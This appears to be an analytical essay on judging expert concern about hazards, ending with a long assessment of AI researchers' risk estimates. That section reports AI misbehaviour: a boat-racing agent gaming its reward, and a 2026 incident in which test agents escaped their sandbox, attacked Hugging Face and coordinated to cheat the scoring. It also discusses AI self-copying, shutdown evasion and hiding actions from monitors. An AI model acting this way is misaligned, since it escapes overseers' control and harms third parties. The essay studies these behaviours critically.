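Scientists with a reason to play down a danger can still be useful evidence. Suppose independent toxicologists are as accurate as the experts in the first worked example, whose worry raised the chance of harm from 5% to 17% and whose lack of worry lowered it to 1.3%. Suppose industry toxicologists demand more proof, so they worry about 40% of harmful chemicals and 5% of harmless ones. Their worry raises the chance of harm from 5% to 30%, and their lack of worry lowers it only to 3.2%. So their worry is stronger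 evidence of harm than that of independent toxicologists, but their lack of worry is weaker evidence of safety. Neither is evidence if the scientists simply repeat what their employer wants, because then their answers don't depend on the danger.

### Whether the nearest experts know best

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than business consultants and scientists at federal organizations or private laboratories.

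Physicists and engineers may have been less worried because they understood the technology, or because they were attached to it. Other cases do not settle the question. The shuttle's engineers were closer to the hardware than its managers and worried more. But the people who built the main engines worried less than NASA's engineers, and Berg noticed that biologists saw dangers in other people's experiments more readily than in their own.

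Part of the difficulty is that no one is an expert on the whole hazard. An engineer knows how a waste container corrodes, and a biologist knows what a dose of radiation does to tissue. An official can ask the engineer how likely a leak is, ask the biologist how harmful a given dose would be, and combine the answers herself. She may find that the biologist is more worried than the engineer only because he expects more leaks, a question outside his field.

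She can also look for people who have the knowledge without the attachment, such as retired engineers and accident investigators. Calibration questions also help. If the engineers who work on a container predict the results of unpublished corrosion tests better than outsiders do, their estimates of corrosion deserve more weight, even if they like their work.

Some differences in concern between groups come from their general outlook. *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (Rothman and Lichter, 1987) suggested that concern about new technologies among some elites was partly a substitute for criticism of American society. Canadian toxicologists who gave higher risk ratings tended to hold more egalitarian views, but the correlation was only 0.20, which accounts for 4% of the variation. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and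 colleagues, 1991) found that political ideology was an important predictor of perceived risk among state legislators but not among scientists.

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues had surveyed 1,011 scientists, apparently the same ones, along with the public and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. They asked them all to rate from 1 to 10 how critical it was for government to reduce the risk from radioactive waste. They then subtracted each person's average rating for six other hazards, including handguns, saccharin and skiing, to remove that person's general level of worry.

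| | Average rating | After subtracting other hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club members | 9.23 | 3.28 |
| General public | 8.45 | 3.25 |
| Scientists | 7.66 | 2.55 |

After the correction, the gap between the Sierra Club and the public almost disappeared, so it mostly reflected worry about hazards in general. Most of the gap between scientists and the public remained. The correction can remove too much of a gap, because one of the six hazards was nuclear power itself. Sierra Club members also gave ratings close to the top of the scale, which left them little room to rate waste above other dangers.

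### Who enters, who leaves and who replies

In February 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division because they thought nuclear power was too dangerous. A survey of the division in March would have missed them. Suppose 40 of the 100 engineers in a field become worried, and half of them leave, along with a tenth of the others. Only 20 of the remaining 74 are then worried, or 27%.

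By contrast, the share of worried experts is too high in a field that people enter because they are already worried. An analyst can check for both problems by tracing everyone who worked on the technology at some earlier date, including those who left, and asking when each began to worry. Some of the scientists who warned against mirror cells had earlier hoped to make them, so they cannot have entered the field out of fear.

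Surveys can distort the share again if worried people are more likely to reply. In this invented survey of 1,000 experts, they are twice as likely:

| | Worried | Not worried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts asked | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Share who reply | 60% | 30% | 39% |
| Replies | 180 | 210 | 390 |

The survey would report that 46% of experts are worried, although the true figure is 30%. An analyst who knew the ratio of worried experts' response rate to that of the others could correct this by dividing the reported odds by it. Here the ratio is two, so odds of 180 to 210 become 90 to 210, which is 30%. If worried experts were instead half as likely to reply, the same 46% would mean that 63% were worried. Analysts rarely know the ratio, but they can report the result for several plausible values.

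If we assume nothing about the people who did not reply, a survey like this shows only that between 18% and 79% of the experts are worried. Real surveys of experts often leave a range at least as wide. Only 31% of the Canadian toxicologists and 36% of the British ones returned their questionnaires. About half of the Canadian replies accepted that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans, so the share of the society's members who accepted this could be anywhere from 16% to 85%.

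Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tried to detect this problem by comparing early and late replies, assuming that people who reply late resemble those who never reply. They tested only the samples with response rates below 60% and found no relationship between lateness and perceived risk. They did not test the scientists, about two-thirds of whom had replied. The method is easy to use but weak. Only 98 legislators replied, so a correlation below about 0.2 would not have been statistically significant. Someone who throws a survey away in annoyance may also differ from someone who forgets it for a month.

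It is better to telephone 50 randomly chosen people who did not reply and ask them only the most important question. If 15 of them (30%) are worried, compared with 46% of those who replied, the analyst has a direct estimate of the difference, 16 percentage points.

### Restraint and attention

Experts may also choose to say less than they believe. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argue that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They think scientific values such as restraint and dispassion lead scientists to demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for mild ones. A general fear of being wrong would not favour low estimates over high ones, so they suggest scientists particularly fear raising a false alarm.

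In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because they had found very high levels of a chlorine compound there. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles that speed up ozone loss did not form, and no hole opened. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole appeared in 2011.

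Besides the rise in sea level, Brysse and colleagues list other outcomes that climate scientists underestimated. By 2007, Arctic summer sea ice had shrunk below the worst case in the IPCC's models. The IPCC's projections also left out the gases that frozen soils could release as they thaw, although these soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

This list is weaker evidence of scientists' restraint than it appears. Several of the reviews behind it used overlapping data, and the IPCC's first report overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. Summer sea ice reached another record low in 2012, but did not fall below it in the following decade. Many of the underestimates arose because scientists could not yet model a process, and they might have left it out even without fear of sounding alarmist.

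The interviews are more direct evidence. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' private best guesses about future climate were often more pessimistic than the published ones. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. But these are two men's impressions, and nobody had recorded the private guesses for comparison.

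Sceptics of climate change allege the opposite bias, that scientists exaggerate to win media attention and research money. Brysse and colleagues found no sign of this in the IPCC's projections. Exaggeration is easier to find in publicity. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the health research they described. Of the releases about animal studies, 36% contained stronger claims about humans than the papers did. A scientist could therefore understate a danger in a joint assessment and overstate it in a press release.

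An official can test whether a group understates or overstates its members' concern by asking each scientist to write down a private estimate, including a worst case, before the group drafts anything. If the private estimates are more alarming than the published text, the group has held back. With swine flu, however, Sencer's memorandum was more alarming than most of the committee's private estimates.

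### How many opinions a thousand signatures contain

Open letters, such as those AI researchers have signed, can have hundreds of signatures. The signatories may have read the same papers and learned from the same teachers, and if so, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of their error by n. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (n−1)ρ. The effective number of experts is therefore

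n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 signatories count as about five independent ones (1,000 divided by 200.8). Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 that this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, however many people sign. Calleo's correction for related calibration questions uses the same idea.

| Experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
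| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The formula misleads anyone who uses the correlation between experts' opinions instead of the correlation between their errors. A thousand engineers will nearly agree on the strength of a steel beam because they all know it, and their agreement is no reason to discount their opinions. An analyst can measure the correlation between errors only on questions with known answers.

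It also assumes that every pair of experts is equally correlated. Suppose the 1,000 signatories are 500 engineers and 500 biologists, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between them. They count as about ten independent experts. Adding one equally accurate, independent person from a third field would raise that number by one, while doubling the number of engineers would barely change it. But to get that benefit, the analyst has to give the new person extra weight, because a simple average would treat her as just one of 1,001 people.

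The formula applies to averages of estimates, so it is little help in judging a specific discovery. If one signatory has noticed that two safety systems depend on the same power supply, someone can check the drawings. A second engineer who checks them provides more evidence than 500 engineers who have only heard about the problem.

A concern can be strong evidence even when the effective number of experts is only five. If five independent experts each have a likelihood ratio of 4, their worry raises a 5% chance of harm to 98%. But a letter does not list the people who read it and refused to sign. With the hit rate and false-alarm rate from the first worked example, each expert who is not worried divides the odds of harm by four, so five who worry and five who do not would leave the chance of harm at 5%.

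If the official has no known answers from which to estimate the correlation, she can ask each signatory which data, models and colleagues they relied on. If nearly all of them name the same experiment, she should treat the letter as little more than one opinion about that experiment, and find out whether anyone has repeated it.

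## Applying the checks to AI researchers' concern

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their errors are probably correlated, so they count as far fewer than 1,100 independent opinions. Signing expresses support for a recommendation about the pace of development, but does not give a probability of harm. An official who wants probabilities and the views of researchers who are not worried has to look at surveys.

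### What AI researchers claim

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents estimated the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18%.

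For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters considered a more specific event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the median answers from spring 2026:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
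| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

These figures do not contradict the AI Impacts survey. The survey's main question sets no date, and it includes a future in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost control. The institute's question excludes that future but includes a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the survivors in control.

Some individuals give much higher estimates. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade above 10%. That is at least five times the median expert's figure for a smaller disaster by 2050. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its summary changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts the period by more than half.

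Broad definitions can also make a concern sound worse than it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which would include the Fukushima accident. In that study, 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by this definition would be over 85%.

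### Who answered

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, or 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Of the 1,489 who answered a version of the extinction question, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%. If we assume nothing about the researchers who didn't answer, the true share could be from 4% to 96%. If researchers with those estimates were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be 34%. If they were half as likely, it would be 68%.

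AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues, mainly using the 2023 survey, that the bias is small. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Fear of extinction is very unlikely to have drawn these people to the survey. But their answers are weak expert evidence, because they had barely considered what they were estimating.

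Some researchers refuse to take part because they dislike the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions were written from a doomer's perspective. A very small, informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that such objectors could be about 10% of those who did not reply. Even if all of them would have given low estimates, the 51% would fall only to about 46%, assuming the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

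Opinion about the pace of development may have changed since the survey, but the samples and wording of later surveys differ too much to show a trend. In December 2024, 34% of respondents preferred slower progress over the next five years, 34% preferred faster progress and 29% the current pace. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

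### What sceptical researchers say

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030, which everyone's survival would not disprove. It has less force against claims about the steps that might lead there, since researchers can test whether AI systems exceed their permissions or help novices grow viruses.

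Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could produce a deadly virus. He compares making one to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. If it were easy, he says, designing drugs would be too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a much more intelligent system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Xing's argument is strong for present systems, but Larsen's reply depends on how capable later systems become, which biologists have no special ability to predict.

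In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations take decades to adopt even very useful technologies. They also distinguish intelligence from power, because a clever system can do only what people give it the means to do. If they are right, people will have time to notice failures and correct them. The argument is weaker where companies give AI systems wide access before they know how the systems behave.

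Other researchers accept that extinction is possible but worry more about other risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10% chance and still name a more immediate problem as their main concern.

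### Four claims with different learning conditions

Worried researchers often combine four claims: AI will soon become far more capable, systems will misbehave, people will misuse them, and the result could be human extinction. Experts have had far better opportunities to learn about some of these than others.

| Claim | What experts can observe | When they learn the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | Test scores and the use of AI at work | Within months for a test, after decades for forecasts of AI that outperforms people at everything |
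| Misbehaviour | Records of what systems do in training and testing | Within days, if someone reads the records |
| Misuse | Experiments with volunteers, and attacks that the attackers try to hide | Within months for an experiment, perhaps never for an attack |
| Extinction | Nothing comparable | Too late to correct an estimate |

### Misbehaviour: the Hugging Face breach

Researchers described the relevant kind of misbehaviour long before 2026. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues warned that a system might raise its score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. The same year, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The boat circled, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race, but it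 scored higher than human players. Others had warned that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to acquire more resources and access than people had given it.

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study dangerous behaviour by AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarizes their findings, published in August. About 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to cheat on it.

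The researchers' older concern was well targeted. They had identified two features that contributed to the breach: a score that stands in for the real aim, and a system able to act beyond its task. Their concern also suggested useful precautions, such as limiting what the agents can access and keeping the scoring rules out of their reach. Someone who feared that machines would come to hate people would have had no reason to protect the scoring system.

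One incident is limited evidence. The test required the agents to hack, so only their choice of targets was surprising. Their apparent motive is better evidence that AI systems exploit scoring rules than that they seek power for its own sake. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. But newspapers do not report the tests in which agents stay within their permissions, so news coverage does not show how often agents exceed them.

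The 2016 warning gave no frequency, so nobody can score its accuracy. An official would need the number of serious violations per thousand runs for each model, including those that had none, to estimate a frequency. AI companies could keep such records, as nurses at the Mayo Clinic did for all their patients.

The breach also exposed a weakness in the learning conditions. According to Insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what the agents were doing. Feedback on misbehaviour can be quick and clear, but it is incomplete if nobody is watching. A capable system that hides its actions would make the feedback even less complete.

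### Misuse: novices in a biology laboratory

AI systems outperform experts on some written tests about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Many researchers therefore feared that AI would enable people without training to make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a series of harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. It randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt the tasks with help from large language models or with ordinary internet resources alone.

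Four of the 77 novices with AI help (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial did not confirm the fear that language models available in mid-2025 would turn novices into capable virologists, but it is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. With so few successes, the 95% range for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. If AI help had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten.

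The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. Novices using it did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. An unplanned combined analysis estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some laboratory training, who may gain more from advice because they can carry it out. It did not test newer models, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. An official should therefore record the strong claim about novices and mid-2025 models as a false alarm, and the wider claim about misuse as unresolved.

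In a 2025 study summarized by Longterm Wiki, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the wider risk of epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kill more than 100,000. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain milestones. The experts estimated that safeguards on AI and screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring it almost back to 0.3%.

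One milestone was for AI to match a leading team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect this until after 2030, but when researchers checked, an existing OpenAI model had already done it. The experts badly underestimated the pace of progress, but that does not show whether the 1.5% estimate was too high or too low. Even at 1.5% a year, a decade without such an epidemic has an 86% chance, so a quiet decade would favour the 0.3% estimate by only about 1.13 to 1.

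Hong and colleagues' trial gives some reason to lower the 1.5%, because the virologists' test was written and the novices struggled with laboratory work. How much to lower it depends on whether the experts were thinking mainly of novices or of people with training, which an official could ask them.

### Pace: a record of errors in both directions

AI researchers have a long history of expecting too much. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Two years later, Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

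More recent forecasts have often been too cautious, including those of AI test scores in the 2022 tournament. Correcting them for the errors of the 1960s would have made them less accurate, so there is no simple historical factor for adjusting today's forecasts.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date moved 17 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, so the earlier forecasts cannot have rested on a firm understanding of how fast AI would improve.

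The wording of the question makes an even larger difference. The 2042 date is for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used an apparently easier standard, which left out physical work and required AI to outperform strong professionals in other occupations. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AI had met this standard. Assuming they would agree by then, the median forecast for the date was 2050, later than AI Impacts' date for all tasks.

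Readers can also mistake a forecast about the panel for a forecast about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of that progress, and the institute corrected its report after a critic pointed out the error.

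The most urgent disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI systems choose which experiments to run. The best system outscored human experts, and scores had been doubling every three months since December 2025. When the researchers put this result into an existing forecasting model, its median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The 2028 date assumes the trend continues and the test reflects work at leading companies. Unlike much real research, the test's tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback.

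Evidence from AI companies calls for the same caution as evidence from any employer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's researchers that AI had made them about four times as productive, but says this is probably too high. It also reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without help. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project whose title predicts an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Both forecasts have near dates, so an official will soon be able to check them against what happened.

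### Extinction: what divides the two sides

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, says that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade does not seem unreasonable. In the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and both statements can be true. His expertise is a reason to take seriously his account of how AI systems learn, but it gave him no practice at estimating the chance of extinction.

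The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* examines why informed people disagree so much. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The institute brought together 22 people in 2023. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

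The concerned group and the sceptics read each other's arguments and discussed them for eight weeks, but neither group moved much towards the other. Both expected powerful AI to arrive, giving about a 90% chance that it would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. If an existential catastrophe requires such AI, the concerned group's forecasts imply about a 22% chance of catastrophe once it arrives, and the sceptics' imply about 0.13%. The ratio between the groups is almost the same as in their overall forecasts of catastrophe.

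The groups also disagreed little about the next few years. They then looked for questions that could be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between their estimates by only about one point.

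They disagreed mainly about the longer run. The sceptics expected change to be slower and thought people would have time to respond. They also gave more weight to how rarely anything has threatened all of humanity, while the concerned group gave more to arguments about what systems more capable than people would do. The groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

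Optimists and pessimists on the institute's 2026 panel also agreed that slower progress would reduce the risk, and Insider.gr reports that both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates when told to assume rapid progress. Evidence about the pace of progress should therefore change an official's estimate of the danger, though it cannot close a gap as large as the one between 20% and 0.12%.

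In the 2026 panel, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was about twice the superforecasters', compared with nearly six times in the 2022 tournament. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the experts' median was lower. The panels had different members, so the lower median may reflect who was asked more than any change of mind.

An official can act without settling the dispute. The superforecasters' 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 implies about 830,000 expected deaths. The cost-loss rule would therefore justify expensive precautions if they worked. But nobody has shown that forecasters are calibrated at probabilities this small, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of how much to spend.

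### Judgements, and what should change them

The concern about misbehaviour has the best support, because researchers named the mechanism years before the breach. The concern about pace should be taken seriously, but the specific dates deserve little trust. The evidence on misuse contradicts only the strongest claim about novices. The extinction concern starts from a well-targeted worry about systems that pursue the wrong aim, but nobody has tested the steps from there to everyone dying, and the concern's accuracy is unknown.

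| Concern | What should increase it | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | AI systems complete long research projects without help, and outside researchers confirm that progress has sped up | Test scores keep rising, but research takes as long as before |
| Misbehaviour | Serious violations per thousand runs increase as models improve, despite new safeguards | The rate falls over several generations of models, and outsiders with full records confirm it |
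| Misuse | In a larger trial with current models, people using AI succeed several times as often | A trial large enough to detect a doubling finds no difference, including among people with some training |
| Extinction | Systems repeatedly evade determined attempts to shut them down, and can obtain money, computers and human help | Far more capable systems remain easy to correct for years, including when testers try to make them resist |
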